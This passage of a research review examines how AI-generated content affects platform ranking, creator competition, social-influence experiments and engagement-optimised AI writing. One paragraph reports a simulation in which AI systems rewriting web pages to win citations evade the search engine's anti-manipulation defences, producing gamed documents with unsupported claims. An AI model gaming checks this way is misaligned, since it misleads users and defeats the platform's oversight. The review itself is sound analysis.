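| 400th | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.41 |

The 100th best item improves if the mean is above about −0.77. It therefore improves at a mean of −0.5, even though the average item is clearly worse, and gets worse at a mean of −1. The gains are largest far down the ranking. Even at a mean of −0.5, the very best item is slightly worse, because the normal distribution thins out so quickly at the top that five times as many draws do not make up for a drop of half a standard deviation.

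Reimers and Waldfogel's general point holds, but their illustration is a little off. They compare 200,000 items with a mean of 0 to a million with a mean of −0.5, and report that the 200th-best item is better in the larger group. On these figures it should be slightly worse, falling from about 3.09 to 3.04, and improvement should start somewhere past the 700th place.

The comparison also depends on what happened to the original items. If all 1,000 remain and AI adds 4,000 more, the 100th best cannot get worse, however bad the new items are. For example, if the new items have a mean of −1.25, the overall mean is −1, but the 100th best is about 1.38, which is better than the original 1.28 and far better than the 1.05 in the table. The items near the top get worse only if AI displaces good human work or makes it worse. The spread of quality also matters, because 5,000 items that are all mediocre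 include no good ones.

Reimers and Waldfogel measure the benefit to buyers with a standard formula from economics, in which it is proportional to

ln(1 + Σ e^δ)

where δ is the quality of an item and the sum runs over all items on offer. An item with a quality of 2 adds 7.4 to the sum, while one with a quality of −2 adds 0.14. Poor items therefore add very little, as Reimers and Waldfogel noted in the first version of the paper, but they never subtract anything.

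In this model, quality means whatever leads people to buy a book, so it is a measure of usage. The paper's current title, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, is more exact.

### What exists and what a ranking can find

The formula for buyers' benefit assumes that buyers can choose any item on offer without having to search for it. Reimers and Waldfogel count the good items that exist, while Zou and Xu ask how many of them a ranking can identify, so both can be right about the same increase in supply.

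Take the 1,000 items with a mean of 0 and the 5,000 with a mean of −0.5 again, and let a platform promote the 100 with the highest test scores. A score is quality plus random noise, and at the original level of supply the noise has a quarter of the variance of quality. The average quality of the promoted items is

μ + i / √(1 + v)

where μ is the mean of the supply, *v* is the variance of the noise, and *i* is how far above the mean the top 100 would be if there were no noise. For 100 items out of 1,000, *i* is 1.755, and for 100 out of 5,000 it is 2.421. If five times as many items share the same total number of test views, *v* rises from 0.25 to 1.25.

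| What the platform has to go on | Promoted items before | Promoted items after |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of quality | 1.76 | 1.92 |
| The same number of test viewers per item | 1.57 | 1.67 |
| The same total number of test views | 1.57 | 1.11 |

The same influx makes the feed better in the first two rows and worse in the third. Testing only a random half of the new items would raise the last figure to about 1.19, still well below its starting value.

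Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, find a similar boundary on the buyers' side. Buyers in their model search at random and incur search costs. If AI items are on average only a little worse than human ones, the extra variety can still attract more buyers. If they are much worse, they clog the market and buyers leave. Better matching technology can shift this boundary. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) likewise weighs higher search costs against lower prices. Free feeds have no prices to cut, so their users would have to search more without that compensation.

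*An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (2026) adds that creators respond to what audiences can detect. In that model, high-quality work survives only while audiences can tell it from the rest without too much effort.

The outcome therefore depends on whether good items multiply along with mediocre ones, whether existing good work survives, how well the platform allocates its test views, and whether new items are made to do well in the test. It also depends on how much the platform can learn about an item without showing it to anyone.

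### Judging items before anyone sees them

If a model could predict quality from content alone, supply could grow without using up more of the audience's attention. Platforms already have some of this information. A ranking model scores many candidates that never reach the feed, and engineers at the Chinese shopping platform Taobao used the high-scoring ones as material for recommendations. According to *From Waste to Discovery* (2026), this required no new model or signal. It worked less well for users with little history, who had fewer such candidates. The engineers advise other teams to first check how accurate their model is on new content. However, the model predicts engagement, so its scores share any flaws engagement has as a proxy for quality.

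Goldberg and Lam give a rough idea of how well prediction from content can work. They trained a model on stock images from before the platform admitted AI images, and used it to predict from an image alone whether it would sell. Its AUC was 0.716, which means that given a random image that sold and a random image that did not, the model scores the first higher about 72% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

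If the model's scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, a filter that keeps 90% of the images that would sell also keeps about 68% of those that would not. A platform facing a hundredfold supply would still have roughly 68 times as much to test. To keep testing at its original level, the filter would have to let through only about 1% of the images that would not sell. Current AI models may do considerably better than this one because they can examine a whole script or video, while this one worked from a numerical summary of each image.

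Zou and Xu doubt that machine review is enough, because they think a machine can tell whether an item meets a minimum standard but not how well it expresses something. It would therefore block garbage but let through a lot of merely competent material. They don't test this claim. They also expect platforms under pressure to protect accounts that already attract advertisers, which amounts to predicting an item's worth from its maker's record. This approach uses no test views, but it doesn't help talented newcomers.

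A prediction made from content also gives producers a new target to optimize for. Someone who can generate a thousand versions of a video for a few dollars can submit them all and learn which features get through the filter.

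## Models of creators who compete for engagement

The selection models above mostly take the quality of new items as given and show whether a platform can find the good ones. But creators also respond to the ranking rule. If a platform ranks items by engagement, creators can earn it with better work or with tricks, and AI makes both easier. Economists and computer scientists study these choices by looking for an equilibrium, in which no creator could do better by changing only their own behaviour.

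### The clickbait and quality game

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, let each creator choose an item's quality *q* and its amount of gaming *g*. Quality here means costly effort that benefits the user, such as checking facts. Gaming is anything that raises engagement but makes the item worse for the user, such as sensational wording. In the simplest version:

- the user's net benefit is q − g/t + b
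- the engagement is q + g
- the creator's cost is q + γg, where γ is at least 0 and less than 1

The user gets a benefit of *b* from an item made with no effort, *t* is the user's tolerance for gaming, and γ is the cost of gaming relative to the cost of quality. Users leave if their net benefit would be negative, so the platform shows the item with the highest engagement among those they would accept. A creator gains 1 if their item is shown, so their expected pay-off is the chance of being shown minus the cost of making the item.

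A unit of gaming raises engagement as much as a unit of quality and costs less. A creator therefore adds gaming until the user is on the point of leaving. Any more gaming has to come with enough extra quality to keep the user, so once *g* exceeds *tb*,

q = g/t − b

and quality and gaming rise together. A well-researched video gets a lurid title because the research lets it get away with one.

Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users about tweets in their feeds. They measured gaming by the author's apparent anger and quality by the number of likes. The correlation between the two was 0.13 in engagement-ranked feeds and 0.09 in chronological ones. This is weak support for the model, because the correlations are small and likes are themselves a form of engagement. If anger attracts likes, the pattern would appear even if angry tweets were no better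 than others.

### A case with two creators

Suppose there are two creators, and all users have t = 1 and b = 0.5. Neither creator can settle on one item, because the other could beat it by doing slightly more. They randomise instead, and in equilibrium an item's chance of winning equals its cost. Each creator's spending is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the winner has spent 2/3 on average. Working through the formulas gives these averages for the item the user sees:

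| Ranking rule | Quality | Engagement | User's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement, gaming free (γ = 0) | 0.67 | 1.83 | 0 |
| By engagement, gaming at half the cost of quality (γ = 0.5) | 0.28 | 1.05 | 0.01 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

When gaming takes no effort, the winning creator puts all their effort into quality. But if a unit of gaming takes half as much effort as a unit of quality, more than half of their effort goes into gaming. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when users are identical, the quality of the content they consume always falls as each unit of gaming takes more effort. They therefore suggest that platforms publish their ranking formulas, so that creators don't waste effort working out how to game them.

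The last column is a reason to doubt that advice. When gaming is free, users get as much quality as under quality ranking, but the gaming cancels out the whole benefit. They would do better with random recommendations, which give creators no reason to add either quality or gaming. The proof covers identical users who get some benefit from an item made without effort (b > 0). If quality means value to the audience, as it does elsewhere in this subject, net benefit is the better measure, and engagement ranking comes last on it.

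Engagement ranking does produce engagement in this example, and when users are identical it never produces less than quality ranking. It can produce less when users differ widely in their tolerance for gaming. If there are N sufficiently different kinds of user, each creator aims at one kind and invests less, because it can expect to win only about 1/N of the audience. Immorlica and colleagues construct cases where the average quality consumed is at most 1/N, compared with 2/3 under quality ranking. With enough kinds of user, engagement is also lower than under quality ranking, so a platform that wanted only engagement would do better to rank by quality if it could measure quality. Even with only two kinds of user, engagement ranking can give users either more or less net benefit than random recommendation.

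The result on random recommendation and the findings of platforms' own experiments could both be true, although they seem to conflict. According to the Integrity Institute's *Ranking by Engagement*, users given engagement-ranked feeds consistently stay longer, and return more in the long run, than users given chronological ones. But such experiments normally change the feed for only some users, while creators keep making the same content for everyone. They therefore measure how well a rule sorts existing content, while the game models what creators make after the rule has been in force for a while.

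### When creators can use AI

In this game, all creators face the same costs. *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) lets costs differ and adds an AI that produces content for free. Creators win attention in proportion to their share of all content, adjusted for quality. The AI learns only from human work, so when humans make less, it produces less content or worse content.

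If every creator can use the AI, the least efficient ones switch to it first. In simulations with 100 creators, more of them switched when the AI was stronger, and fewer when the audience was larger. If the number of creators grows much faster than the audience, almost everyone switches and only a few of the most efficient still work by hand, though those few can do well. As the AI improved, the total output and earnings of human creators fell, but the average per remaining human rose, partly because the weakest were no longer counted and partly because the others faced less competition.

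Yao and colleagues also simulated five topics of different popularity. Human creators favoured the popular topics at first, then moved towards niche ones once the AI was strong enough, because the AI had less human work to learn from on niche topics.

Coexistence is not always stable. In one example, creator A switches to AI, and creator B responds to the tougher competition by making less content. The AI then has less to train on and gets worse, so A goes back to working by hand. That gives B a reason to switch, and the cycle never ends.

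The model combines quality and quantity into one number, so it cannot distinguish one excellent video from fifty passable ones, a difference that matters for ranking.

How long humans keep competing with AI may depend on how quickly their work becomes outdated. *How to Strategize Human Content Creation in the Era of GenAI?* (Esmaeili, Lim and colleagues, 2024) models humans as one team competing with one AI for a new user each round. Suppose winning the user is worth 1 and making a human item costs 0.6. If 80% of users choose the human item, the team gains an average of 0.2 a round. If the AI catches up and users split evenly, the team loses an average of 0.1 a round and should stop.

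On a topic like history, where old work stays useful, the AI keeps learning from everything humans have made, and human creators eventually leave. Old news, by contrast, loses value as training material. If it loses half its value each round and humans make one item a round, the AI never has more than the equivalent of one fresh item to learn from. Human creators can therefore stay, and sometimes they do better by pausing while the AI's training material loses value. Esmaeili and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that can look up current articles would behave as if news lost value more slowly. AI systems that search the web already do this, so covering news protects human creators less than the basic model suggests.

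Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, models AI and human content as equal in quality. AI items are free and users cannot tell them from human ones, but the AI makes too much of some kinds of content and too little of others. People who create without AI make the kind of content they like themselves.

Suppose half the audience wants cooking videos and half wants birdwatching videos, but 80% of the AI's output is about cooking. With one setting of the model, and ignoring the platform's cut, an item earns

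√(share of the audience that wants it / its kind's share of supply)

If everyone uses the AI, a cooking video earns 0.79 and a birdwatching video 1.58. AI users cannot choose which they get, so they earn 0.95 on average. Making a birdwatching video by hand is worthwhile if it costs less than the difference, 0.63. At a cost of about 0.40, roughly a tenth of creators end up making birdwatching videos by hand, and they earn no more after costs than the AI users do. Total engagement is about 3% below what a perfect match between supply and demand would produce, compared with 5% if nobody works by hand.

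Human creators survive in this example because Chaimanowong treats customising AI output, such as directing it towards birdwatching, as work with a cost. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) predicts that cheap generation will fill such gaps, because most niche content has too small an audience to justify the normal cost of making it. If a one-line prompt is enough to get a good birdwatching video, the AI can meet the demand and nobody has a financial reason to make one by hand. The prediction that humans will retreat to niches therefore depends on AI staying hard to steer, or worse than humans, in those niches.

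A platform may also decide how much of the market to leave to human creators. In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026), a platform sells AI content alongside the work of two human creators, and a creator leaves if sales don't cover the cost of taking part. In one case, the platform earns most by selling as much AI content as it can without driving either creator out, which leaves one of them with only just enough to stay.

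In most of these models, creators either use AI or work by hand, which leaves out the common practice of combining the two. Research described by the University of Florida (2026) suggests that professionals do best by combining AI with their own skills, as long as consumers like the result. Modellers also don't have to assume that AI content is worse than human work. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026), which models a rule that creators must disclose their use of AI, allows AI content to be either worse or better.

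### When quality gets cheaper too

An optimist could reply that AI makes real quality easier to produce, as well as tricks. Creators competing for engagement could then offer better research, better pictures and clearer explanations, and audiences would benefit.

We can test this in the clickbait game by returning to the case with γ = 0.5 and dividing the cost of both quality and gaming by ten, then by a hundred, while keeping the value of being shown at 1.

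| Cost of quality and gaming | Quality consumed under engagement ranking | User's net benefit under engagement ranking | User's net benefit under quality ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.28 | 0.01 | 1.17 |
| One tenth | 4.28 | Almost 0 | 7.17 |
| One hundredth | 44.3 | Almost 0 | 67.2 |

When creators' costs fall, quality rises a lot. Under engagement ranking, users gain nothing from this, because every improvement lets creators add more gaming before anyone leaves. Under quality ranking, the same fall in costs makes users far better off.

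Adding creators lowers the average quality of the item shown much less than the average quality of all items. When gaming is free and quality has its original cost, the average quality with P creators is 1/P for all items and P/(2P − 1) for the item shown. Going from two creators to a hundred cuts the average for all items from 0.5 to 0.01, but the average for the item shown only from 0.67 to 0.50. The drop is smaller for users because the game assumes that the platform can find the best item at no cost, without the limits on test exposure that real platforms face.

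Quality probably can't rise forever either. If there is a best possible item, and making it with as much gaming as users will tolerate costs less than 1/P, every creator makes that item. They all get the same engagement score, so the platform can't use engagement to choose between them and has to choose at random.

The optimist's reply works if raising engagement through quality comes to cost less than raising it through gaming. If quality cost 0.1 per unit and gaming cost 0.5, creators in this game would stop gaming completely, and ranking by engagement would give the same result as ranking by quality. The outcome therefore depends on the relative cost of the two, and a fall in both costs is little evidence for the reply. A misleading headline cost almost nothing to produce even before AI, so the cost of quality has more room to fall, but it would have to fall below a cost that is already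 close to zero.

Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) found that AI assistance sped up professionals' early progress but sharply reduced the returns to further effort, and that many gave up some final quality to save time. If that is typical, AI greatly reduces the effort needed for decent work but not for excellent work. *Pandora Box or Golden Fleece* (Gao, Wang and Huang, 2025) reaches a related theoretical result, that AI tools raise quality but creators may become less creative.

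*Flattening Supply Chains* (Ali, Immorlica and colleagues, 2025) offers the best theoretical support for the optimist, because in its model cheaper production leads to higher quality in equilibrium. One creator serves an established audience for a fixed fee per viewer, which can stand for the nuisance of adverts. Viewers can use the same technology to make something for themselves, so the creator has to offer enough quality to keep them from doing so.

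Suppose, as an invented example, that an item of quality *w* costs *kw*² to make and that ten viewers each pay a fee of 0.5. A viewer working alone would make an item of quality 1/(2*k*) and gain 1/(4*k*) after costs. To match that gain after the fee, the creator must offer a quality of 0.5 + 1/(4*k*). When *k* is 1, the creator offers 0.75, while a viewer would make an item of quality 0.5. When *k* falls to 0.1, the creator offers 3, and a viewer working alone would make an item of quality 5. The viewer still accepts the creator's item because making the better one would cost more than the fee. When *k* reaches 0.01, the creator would have to offer 25.5, which costs 6.5 to make and brings in only 5. The creator therefore leaves, and viewers make their own items at a quality of 50.

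In this model, cheaper production does raise quality, though the creator's improvements lag behind what the technology allows. But the model includes no gaming or ranking. Quality improves because viewers know how good an item is and can leave for a real alternative. The model therefore supports the optimist's view more in markets where people can judge what they are getting, such as a subscription to a writer they know, than in a feed of strangers' videos.

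### What equilibrium models leave out

These models mostly leave out learning. In the clickbait game, users know an item's quality and gaming before they consume it, and they refuse anything that would leave them worse off. Real clickbait works because people find out what an item is like only after they click. If users accept items that they later regret, creators need less quality to support a given amount of gaming, and net benefit can fall below zero. People may learn over time which creators to avoid, but the game has only one round, so nobody can build or lose a reputation. An equilibrium also only describes where behaviour might settle, and creators who adapt to better AI every few months may never reach one.

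These models also omit fake audiences. Creators in them invest in quality only because users leave when content is poor, and bots stay regardless. Suppose creators in the two-creator case could buy fake engagement that the platform counted as real, at a lower price per unit than quality or gaming. They would spend their whole budget on it and upload items that took no effort to make. Users would get the same result as under random recommendation, while the platform recorded plenty of engagement.

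Most of these games also fix the ranking rule, although platforms change theirs often. In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, Chen, Li and Preuss (2025) let the platform choose how to distribute attention. To maximise advertising revenue, it filters out the least able creators, shows the work of those of medium ability only to people interested in their subject, and makes the work of the most able go viral even among people who are not. This rule is optimal for a given set of creators, so the model still does not describe a platform and its creators repeatedly reacting to each other.

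*Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) simulates such reactions for AI search engines, where websites compete to be cited in the answers. When the engine introduced conventional defences against manipulation, the AI systems that rewrote pages to attract citations adapted. Their new versions were worse documents and contained unsupported claims. Citations in AI answers differ from engagement in a feed, but the simulation shows how a rule change meant to stop gaming can lead to content that is still gamed and also less accurate.

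## Experiments on whether popularity tracks quality

Experiments can measure how strongly people follow a crowd, which models of popularity have to assume. Experiments can also repeat a song's release with different first listeners to see whether it becomes a hit each time. The charts can't show this because a song normally gets only one chance to succeed.

### Eight copies of one music market

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran the same market several times. They put 48 songs by unknown bands on a website called Music Lab and attracted 14,341 visitors, mostly from a site popular with teenagers and young adults. A visitor who clicked on a song heard it, rated it from one to five stars, and could then download it for free.

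The site assigned visitors at random. A fifth joined a control group and saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs, no downloads and the same mix of people, so the final charts could differ only through chance and the influence of earlier visitors.

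Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the control group. In the random-order version, the songs appeared in a grid, shuffled for each visitor. In the ranked version, visitors to the worlds saw a single list with the most downloaded songs at the top, which is closer to what a platform does.

The measure of quality was a song's share of downloads in the control group, where nobody knew what others had chosen. It reflects the song's appeal to this audience, with no expert involved. Downloads agreed with what people said they liked, in that a larger share of listeners downloaded the songs with higher star ratings (a correlation of 0.87).

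Visible counts made success more unequal. In both versions, popular songs took a larger share of downloads in all eight worlds than in the control group, and the ranked list increased the gap. Counts also made success harder to predict. Salganik and colleagues measured this by comparing each song's market share in every pair of worlds, so a song with 5% in one world and 2% in another differed by three percentage points. The average difference was larger with the ranked list. In both versions, it was also larger than the difference between random halves of the control group, so chance differences between small groups cannot explain all of it.

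Better songs still did better on average. The best rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could end up almost anywhere. A download chart from one world would therefore have helped a listener avoid the worst songs, but would have been a poor guide to which of two decent songs was better.

Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalyzed the data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*. They found that social influence affected which songs people tried, but had no material effect on whether people downloaded a song once they had heard it. This is a reason to trust download rates more than download totals. If 40 of 200 listeners download one song and 12 of 30 download another, the first has more downloads, but twice the share of listeners downloaded the second. The finding is also a reason to be wary of clicks and views, because they record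 the decision to try something, which social influence does affect.

### Whether good songs recover

Salganik and Watts published a harsher test in 2008. In two new worlds, they let a chart form and then secretly reversed it, so that the top song took the last song's place and download count, the second song swapped with the 47th, and so on. Van de Rijt reanalysed the results in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019). At first, the false counts led people to download the worse songs more often than their quality warranted. But in all 20 pairs where the swap had favoured the worse song, the better one then gained ground. Among later visitors, the original number one led the song that had replaced it by 99 downloads to 58 in one world and by 75 to 74 in the other.

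Van de Rijt also split the downloads in each of the original Music Lab worlds into an earlier and a later half, and compared the song rankings in each half with the control group's. The table gives the average correlation across the eight worlds. The rows for no visible counts are based on samples of similar size from the control group, so they indicate about how high the correlation could go.

| | Earlier downloads | Later downloads |
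|---|---|---|
| Random order, counts visible | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Random order, no counts visible | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Ranked list, counts visible | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Ranked-list version, no counts visible | 0.83 | 0.75 |

Van de Rijt concludes that the correction was nearly complete by the end. This is fair for the random-order version, but with the ranked list the worlds were still well short of full correction, and in one of the eight the match between popularity and quality got worse. The ranked version is more relevant because feeds and online shops also put popular items first.

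The recovery happens because a worse option can keep its percentage lead only if it attracts at least as large a share of new choosers as it did of earlier ones. Suppose 15% of people would choose song A over song B if left alone, but 19 of the first 20 happen to choose A. If the next people give equal weight to the crowd and their own taste, 55% of them choose A. That is still a majority but less than 95%, so A's percentage lead shrinks and later choosers see a weaker signal.

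It may shrink very slowly, though. If people give the crowd a weight of *w* and their own taste a weight of 1 − *w*, the gap between A's share and its natural 15% is on average proportional to

n^(−(1 − w))

where *n* is the number of people who have chosen so far. With equal weights, the gap halves by the time 80 people have chosen. With *w* at 0.9, it takes about 20,000.

In most of the experiments van de Rijt reviewed, people gave other people's choices much less weight than that. For example, telling people that a petition had over a million signatures, rather than fewer than 100, raised the share willing to sign from 62% to 67%. Van de Rijt also ran a new experiment with seven choices between two options, such as pictures or song fragments, and enough participants for each option's share to settle. The option that people preferred when choosing alone eventually won every time.

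All of this assumes that people can still easily find the unpopular option. Van de Rijt explicitly excludes cases with limited shelf space or unequal media attention, and a feed has both. If a good video does poorly in its test exposure, no later viewers will see it and correct the mistake.

### One false vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested a much smaller intervention on a working website. The site, which they could not name, resembled Reddit, and the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News. As soon as a comment was posted, the researchers randomly gave it a false up-vote, a false down-vote or no vote. Observatório da Imprensa reports 4,049 false up-votes and 1,942 false down-votes. Because the assignment was random, the groups of comments were equally good on average, so any lasting difference in their scores came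 from that single vote.

A false up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up, and viewers did not correct it with extra down-votes. These comments ended up scoring 25% higher on average. False down-votes attracted more down-votes, but also up-votes from people who apparently thought the comment had been treated unfairly. According to the review *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, the final scores of the falsely down-voted comments did not differ significantly from those of untouched comments.

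At least part of the effect of a false up-vote was a change of opinion. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports little evidence that the false up-vote only attracted people who vote generously. More people voted on the altered comments, but the voters were not noticeably different, and some groups of users gave a higher proportion of up-votes than usual.

The herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT or general news. Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, wondered whether the asymmetry was specific to this site, where users may have been inclined to vote up anyway.

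A 25% advantage is far from winner-take-all. Of two equally good comments, the one with the false up-vote would end up with about 56% of their combined score. The advantage matters more if a platform promotes whatever passes a threshold, because the false up-vote made a comment 30% more likely to reach a very high score. The asymmetry between up-votes and down-votes also favours people who promote their own work over people who attack a rival's, and Aral warned that marketers and political operatives could exploit it.

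High engagement counts can make people less careful about what they share. Filippo Menczer's lab built a game called Fakey that imitates a news feed and awards points for sharing reliable news and flagging doubtful articles. Menczer wrote for Nieman Lab that players were more likely to like or share articles from low-credibility sources, and less likely to flag them, when they could see that many other people had engaged with those articles.

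### What Twitter's ranking gave people

Even when people make up their own minds, they may not be glad of what they clicked on. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues audited Twitter in February 2023 to see whether its engagement-based ranking gave users what they said they wanted. They had 806 users in the United States install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had picked for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. They then showed each user both sets in random order and asked about each tweet, including how angry the author seemed and whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

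The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Users' answers | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm's tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, and they left readers thinking worse of that side.

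If the answers followed a bell curve, a difference of +0.06 would mean that a user preferred a random tweet from the algorithm to a random chronological one about 52% of the time. For political tweets, the figure would be about 45%. Overall, the algorithm did slightly better than a chronological list of tweets from accounts that users had chosen. The extra time people spent on Twitter with the engagement-based feed was therefore poor evidence that they liked the tweets much more.

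Milli and colleagues then ranked tweets by stated preference. They scored roughly twenty tweets per user, giving each tweet 1 point if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't want more, and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and happier than the algorithm's.

But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Asking people what they want may therefore give them a more pleasant feed that also challenges them less. The scale had only three values, so many tweets tied. A variant that broke these ties according to whether tweets expressed hostility to the other side greatly reduced such hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side.

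The audit covers one point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The pool was also only twenty tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had already selected. A platform with thousands of candidate posts might find civil ones from the other political side that people would be happy to read.

### Why behaviour can mislead

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan offer a theoretical reason for such gaps in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). People often do things in the moment that they don't want on reflection. In their model, users can have long sessions and get very little from them. A platform can also make changes that steadily raise engagement until users suddenly quit altogether.

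An invented example shows how both can happen. Someone opens an app for news of friends, which is worth 5 to them. After each item there is a probability *p* that they can't resist another, so they watch p/(1 − p) extra items on average. Each extra item reduces the session's value by 0.5 because they later regret the time. When *p* is 0.8, they watch four extra items and the session is worth 3. If the platform makes the next item more tempting and *p* rises to 0.9, they watch nine, and the session is worth only 0.5. At 0.92 the session's value is negative, and a user who notices this deletes the app.

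Suppose the platform had instead raised *p* to 0.9 by adding items that people were glad to have seen, each worth 0.2. The user would again watch nine, but the session would be worth 6.8. The viewing data for the two changes would look the same until people started to quit. Kleinberg and his co-authors conclude that more engagement can make users happier or less happy, depending on how the content changes.

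The argument that behaviour can be misleading applies most to things people do on impulse, one after another, and less to choices they stop to think about, such as buying a book.

### Star ratings and book critics

Crowd ratings look much more useful in a study of books. Reimers and Waldfogel (2021), in *Digitization and Pre-purchase Information*, estimated that Amazon's star ratings added more than ten times as much consumer surplus as professional reviews did. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers think something is worth and what they pay for it.

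To measure how star ratings affect sales, Reimers and Waldfogel tracked more than 10,000 books on Amazon's American, Canadian and British sites every day of 2018. They compared the same book across sites, where its ratings can differ, because a good book tends to sell well and get good ratings even if buyers ignore the stars. If a book's rating rises in the United States but not in Britain, and its American sales then improve relative to its British ones, the book's quality can't be the reason. To measure the effect of critics' reviews, they looked for a jump in sales just after a review appeared.

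Amazon publishes sales ranks but not sales, so the study used known sales of bestsellers to estimate sales from rank. It estimated that sales are proportional to rank^(−0.45), so a book that climbs from 2,000th to 1,000th sells about 37% more. A 1% higher star rating raised sales by about 0.6% on average. A New York Times review raised sales by 55% over the first five days, but by only 2.8% over the year.

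Reimers and Waldfogel then estimated what these changes in sales were worth to readers. To approximate what buyers would have expected without stars, they predicted each book's rating from its publisher, its genre and the author's previous experience, which explained about a third of the variation in ratings. Stars help when a book turns out better or worse than that prediction. Suppose stars lead 100 more people to buy a surprisingly good book, and their gains, after paying for it, are spread evenly between $0 and $2. Together they gain about $100. If stars lead 100 people to avoid a disappointing book, and their losses would have been spread evenly over the same range, they save about $100.

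In 2018, star ratings were worth $35.83 million to American book buyers, and professional reviews were worth $3.18 million. The benefit of star ratings was about 12 cents per physical book Amazon sold, and nearly all of it came from people buying better books instead of worse ones.

Stars added more than critics' reviews overall because they covered more books. On the books that critics reviewed, the reviews added about twice as much as the stars. But critics reviewed only a few percent of new books and almost ignored some genres. In cookery and crime fiction, stars added over 300 times as much as reviews, while in political science they added less than reviews. The overall ratio also depends on the modelling, and the 2020 working paper put it at about 15. Even if buyers could have asked 20 friends who had read each book, stars would still have added about three times as much as reviews.

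All these figures assume that star ratings are accurate. *Drowning in products* (2021), the American Economic Association's summary, notes that the study uses them to measure a book's appeal. The study shows that buyers respond to stars and estimates how much they gain if the stars are right, but it doesn't test whether they are. If early raters had inflated a book's score, as a false vote raised comments' scores, the model would have counted some of the resulting sales as a benefit.

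Stars had almost no effect on the sales of books with the fewest ratings, and their effect grew as ratings accumulated. Buyers seemed to be sceptical of stars based on few ratings, which is sensible, but it also means that stars do little for a new book until some people have tried it and rated it.

### When popularity carries information

*Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* uses the usual example of a busy restaurant to explain when herding is rational. The crowd has to know something that the newcomer doesn't. A full room is good evidence of quality if the diners live nearby and have eaten there before, but hardly any if they are tourists who went in because it looked full.

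Music Lab downloads and Amazon stars came largely from people who had already tried the song or book, so they are better evidence of quality than clicks. Star ratings also record readers' disappointment, which sales counts don't. But both signals depend on enough people having tried an item, and mistakes get corrected only if other people keep finding the items that started badly. The Twitter audit raises a different problem, since people can react sincerely and independently to a post they would rather not have seen.

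None of these studies examined a supply of content made mostly by AI. The Music Lab experiments ended in 2005, the vote study was published in 2013, the book data are from 2018, and the Twitter audit took place in February 2023. People made nearly all the items, and making them took some effort.

Music Lab's songs were filtered before the experiment began. They came from a site where about 42,000 bands had pages, and many of the recordings there were very poor. Salganik and colleagues drew only from the roughly 1,000 bands that paid about $10 a month for extra features. In the random-order version, each of the 48 songs they used got about 57 plays per world. With 4,800 songs and the same visitors, the average would have been less than one play, and many of the best songs would have had no listeners.

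## Experiments in which AI writes for the metric

The bands on Music Lab recorded their songs without knowing how the site's visitors would react, but a producer with a language model can collect reactions and then generate material to suit them. Researchers have tried this with sales pitches, campaign speeches, news posts, answers to questions and advertisements.

A producer who uses AI to write for engagement normally works from predicted engagement. The prediction may not match what people click on, and clicks may be a poor guide to quality. Most of the experiments test only one of these two possibilities.

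### Prompting, selecting and training

The simplest way to have AI write for engagement is to ask a model for a post that will get a lot of likes, perhaps with some successful posts as examples. A producer can also generate many variants, predict how each will do, and publish the one predicted to do best. The most thorough method is to train the model on audience reactions, so that it produces more of whatever did well.

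Selection is the easiest case to analyze. Suppose a shop generates *n* descriptions of a product and publishes the one with the highest predicted engagement. Quality varies between descriptions with a standard deviation of 1, and the prediction equals quality plus an independent error with the same standard deviation. If m(n) is the average maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, the published description has, on average, a predicted engagement of √2 · m(n) and a quality of m(n)/√2.

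The last column of the table differs only in that one description in a hundred contains an invented feature. This feature lowers the description's quality by 3 but always puts it ahead of every honest description.

| Descriptions generated | Predicted engagement of the winner | Quality of the winner | Quality of the winner if some invent features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.70 |
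| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | −1.13 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −1.94 |

With random errors, quality keeps rising as the batch grows, but only half as fast as the prediction. With invented features, quality rises at first because a batch of ten descriptions rarely contains an invented feature. A batch of a thousand almost always does, so a shop that chooses from more descriptions ends up with a worse one.

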